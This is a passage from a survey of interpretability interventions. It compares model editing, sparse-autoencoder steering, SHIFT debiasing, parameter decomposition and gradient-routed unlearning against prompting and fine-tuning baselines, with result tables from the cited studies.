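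An expert this small is also close to a transcoder latent, except that it is part of the model and so leaves no error term. But more experts means more units to interpret, and a general expert could split into many narrow ones, as latents do in larger dictionaries. Lasy and colleagues point out that readable routing seems to require more experts than is efficient for a given training budget, and more than the leading open models use.

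## Does finding the parts let one change the behavior?

Finding the parts behind a behavior doesn't guarantee that one can change the behavior, for example to delete a private email address or to stop a classifier from relying on gender. A successful change also doesn't prove that the behavior was in the parts that changed.

Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the score of "France" after "Paris is located in", and no later layer affects the answer. Editing a later layer so that it adds 5 to the score of "Italy" changes the answer, even though that layer didn't store the fact. The early layer may also be a poor place for the edit, because the model might use the same information to work out which language people speak in Paris, and that answer could change too.

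Besides comparing behavior before and after the edit, an intervention study should try a simple method such as prompting or fine-tuning, make a similar edit elsewhere in the model, and check what else changed.

### Editing facts where the model stores them

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to replace it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors for the fact's subject so that the model can no longer answer correctly. The method then restores the original MLP activations in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

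They then edited the facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

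Part of this result may come from a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

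"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up over several others. The paper doesn't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because where a model carries a fact and where an edit works best are different questions.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined the opposite inference, from a successful edit to where a behavior is located. They started from an earlier method that picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the output of each of these heads made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had little effect. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in those 16 heads.

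But the earlier method had calculated the directions from the same activations it used to choose the heads, so it may have worked badly on other heads. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning all the layers. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked about as well as the larger edits, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

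### A better location for some facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that finding the parts does help if researchers look for the ones that retrieve a fact. Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so it may instead favor parts that turn the retrieved fact into an answer. If an edit changes only those parts, a differently worded question may still retrieve the original fact.

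They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the retrieval layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the parts that causal tracing had picked, random parts, all the MLPs, or the whole model.

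The edits to the retrieval layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits to the other locations, by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the facts the edits were meant to remove when causal tracing had guided the edits, but only about 20% when the edits were to the retrieval layers.

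This is better evidence than a successful edit alone, because it compares edits at different locations and tests whether the fact is really gone. But the advantage wasn't universal. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most locations did about equally well. Guo and colleagues also agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their retrieval layers are whole dense MLPs, so the result is better evidence for finding the right stage of a computation than for sparsity.

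### Steering with dictionary latents

Dictionaries offer much smaller units to change. To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher picks a latent whose label matches a concept and adds its direction to the activations while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared this with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model separately scored each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

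| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect and to add the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds a latent's direction | 0.165 |

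SAEs performed worse than even the difference between two averages, although the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. With every method, steering more strongly also made the model worse at following the instruction.

Poor labels explain some of this, but better detection didn't improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

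Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest an explanation: some latents mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One latent fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from that word. Another promoted the word "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The researchers therefore amplify each latent on a neutral prompt and keep it only if the words it is supposed to promote become likely.

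They report that this makes SAEs two to three times better at steering, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain:

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, most of the improvement appeared before any filtering. The filter also discards latents that steer badly, so the remaining concepts are probably easier than the full 500 on which Wu and colleagues tested the other methods.

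*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by averaging over how many concepts each filter keeps. Its own filter uses descriptions of both what activates a latent and what the latent does. On Gemma 2 2B, this filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' filter, which implies that Arad and colleagues' filter did about 6% worse than none. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so a 23% gain still leaves SAEs far below the 0.731 that prompting scored in AxBench for the same model and layer.

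In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better results by improving the labels. They matched latents to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the steering scores came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that some latents with accurate labels do affect the output as expected.

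The LoRA score comes from different concepts, so the comparison with it isn't entirely fair. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Even with the new labels, SAEs didn't match prompting overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than in products.

Choosing which latents to steer remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing those with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behavior often steer about as well, perhaps because the dictionary has split one feature among several latents.

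### Removing a cue nobody labeled

Prompting is hard to beat when someone can describe the behavior they want. Dictionaries are more likely to beat it when the task is to find and remove a cue that always accompanies the right answer in the training data. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, set up such a case with a classifier that tells professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data, so the classifier could learn to detect either one.

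Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train SAEs on the language model underneath the classifier, in this case Pythia-70M.
2. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's decision.
3. Have a person read what activates each latent and mark those that are irrelevant to the profession.
4. Set the marked latents to zero and, if desired, retrain the classifier with those latents still off.

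The researchers then tested the classifier on balanced data, with men and women in both professions. The second column below shows how well its decisions predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
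| CBP, a competing method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Idealized version with neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT beat both the competing method and its own neuron-based version, and with retraining it nearly matched the oracle, the best result the researchers thought possible. Removing the gender latents didn't reduce accuracy on profession. This is probably the strongest practical result for dictionaries, because nobody had to know in advance that gender was the problem or collect examples that separated it from profession.

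The comparison with neurons is less convincing. Marks and colleagues define neurons as individual entries of vectors such as an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they used the activations inside the MLP instead. The test also covers only one small model and two professions, with a cue that is easy to recognize. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries did as well as trained ones at causal editing, so running SHIFT with a partly random dictionary would be a useful control.

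### Steering with groups of latents

If a dictionary splits a concept among several latents, changing them together might work better than changing one. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) find such groups by looking for latents in neighboring layers whose activations are correlated over the tokens of a prompt. They link two latents if the correlation is above 0.9, drop any that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treat each remaining connected set as a module.

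Turning off the module for China and turning up the one for Nigeria made Gemma 2 2B answer "English" when asked about China's language. Turning off the module for capital cities and turning up the one for languages changed the relation instead. The table shows how often such changes gave the intended answer:

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
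| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are impressive, since changes to two modules at once have to combine correctly. But changing only the relation never made the model give a synonym, an antonym or a past tense when the prompt asked for something else. These results may depend on the model storing each concept and relation separately, which seems less likely for verbs.

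Deng and colleagues report that the modules capture concepts more completely than single latents do, and that removing one often leaves other tasks intact. Prompting would be an unbeatable baseline for changing the model's answer, since anyone who wants Nigeria's language can ask for it, so the experiment is useful as a test of what the modules represent. Labels are a poor way to find the modules, because none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

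### Fine-tuning a single number

Parameter decomposition lets researchers restrict fine-tuning to pieces of the weights that someone has already examined. In an exploratory experiment in 2026, one of VPD's developers tried to make the 67-million-parameter model from that work unable to predict German while leaving its English intact. Training could only rescale existing pieces, which meant strengthening, weakening or reversing them.

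The first attempt rescaled the 16 pieces that seemed most relevant to German. It usually also damaged French, Spanish and Italian, because the training objective protected only English. The labels suggest that the chosen pieces were too broad, since most dealt with foreign languages in general and only one mentioned German alone. Rescaling just that piece, which means training a single number, worked better and barely affected French and Spanish.

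Training the single number took about four German tokens to raise the model's loss on German to the level of random guessing, and it raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens. Restricting LoRA to the matrix that contains the German piece reduced the data it needed, but it still needed more than four tokens and did a lot of damage to the other languages. So the benefit came partly from choosing the right matrix and partly from targeting the particular piece within it.

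The model still got worse at Italian, apparently because the piece also responds to Italian, which its label didn't mention. The comparison also favors the decomposition, because finding and labeling the pieces had already used plenty of German text. LoRA overtook the 16-piece version as the German training data grew. Without a similar test using SAE latents, we can't tell whether decomposing the weights was necessary.

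### Deciding in advance where a behavior will go

All of these methods look for a behavior after training. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where the behavior is located during training. When the model trains on text about a chosen subject, the method sets the gradients to zero for every weight outside a chosen region, so the text changes only the weights in that region.

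In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built on this idea and on 2025 work by Shilov and colleagues to create models where the location of certain facts is known. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed close to that of the original models.

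The researchers then used existing methods to remove the details of some of these people. They scored each method on whether it had changed the right weights, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that it changed them no more than any others. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method that was given the right weights in advance scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO was nearly as good at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

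The methods differed when the researchers tried to recover the addresses. They trained the edited models further on other people's details, then asked each model about every forgotten person 200 times. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, even though its training objective was very simple, and it damaged general abilities less than SimNPO did. But for phone and driver's license numbers, the two methods resisted recovery equally well. The informed method also used a different objective from the others, so applying that objective to a random set of weights would show more clearly how much the location contributed.

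Knowing where a network stores a fact can help to remove it permanently, but ordinary removal methods don't find that location by themselves. A general sparsity penalty on active units or nonzero weights favors using few of them, but doesn't control which behaviors share them. For example, the piece that handles German also handles Italian. Gradient routing can keep two subjects in separate weights even if sharing weights would be more efficient.

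Confining information to chosen weights requires someone to decide before training which subjects to isolate, and to label the text about them. The invented people in LACUNA appear nowhere else in the training data, but text about a real person could go unlabeled, and then every weight could learn from it. Knowing which weights hold the information also doesn't make them understandable. In LACUNA they are scattered at random through the model, and reading them would explain nothing about how it recalls an address. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights or modules during training, because dense models may not store memories in any one place.

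### Which interventions beat a plain baseline?

Among dictionary methods, SHIFT has the best evidence, because it beat a competing method on a task where better data, the usual remedy, wasn't available. Prompting still works better for steering toward a concept that someone can name. In one small model, parameter decomposition beat LoRA at removing German with very few examples. VPD's earlier hand edit to emoticons had only a partial advantage over LoRA, and only when examples were scarce.

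The evidence is thinner for sparsity imposed in other places. Rescaling a single neuron changed Llama's answers, and channels in a weight-sparse model steered a dense one through bridges, but neither experiment showed an advantage over prompting or fine-tuning. Kamath and colleagues changed what attention heads read, but they too were testing an explanation, not a practical way to control a model. In the closest test for experts, Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the "standing committee". This lowered exam accuracy in general instead of removing one chosen ability, and they did not block other experts for comparison.
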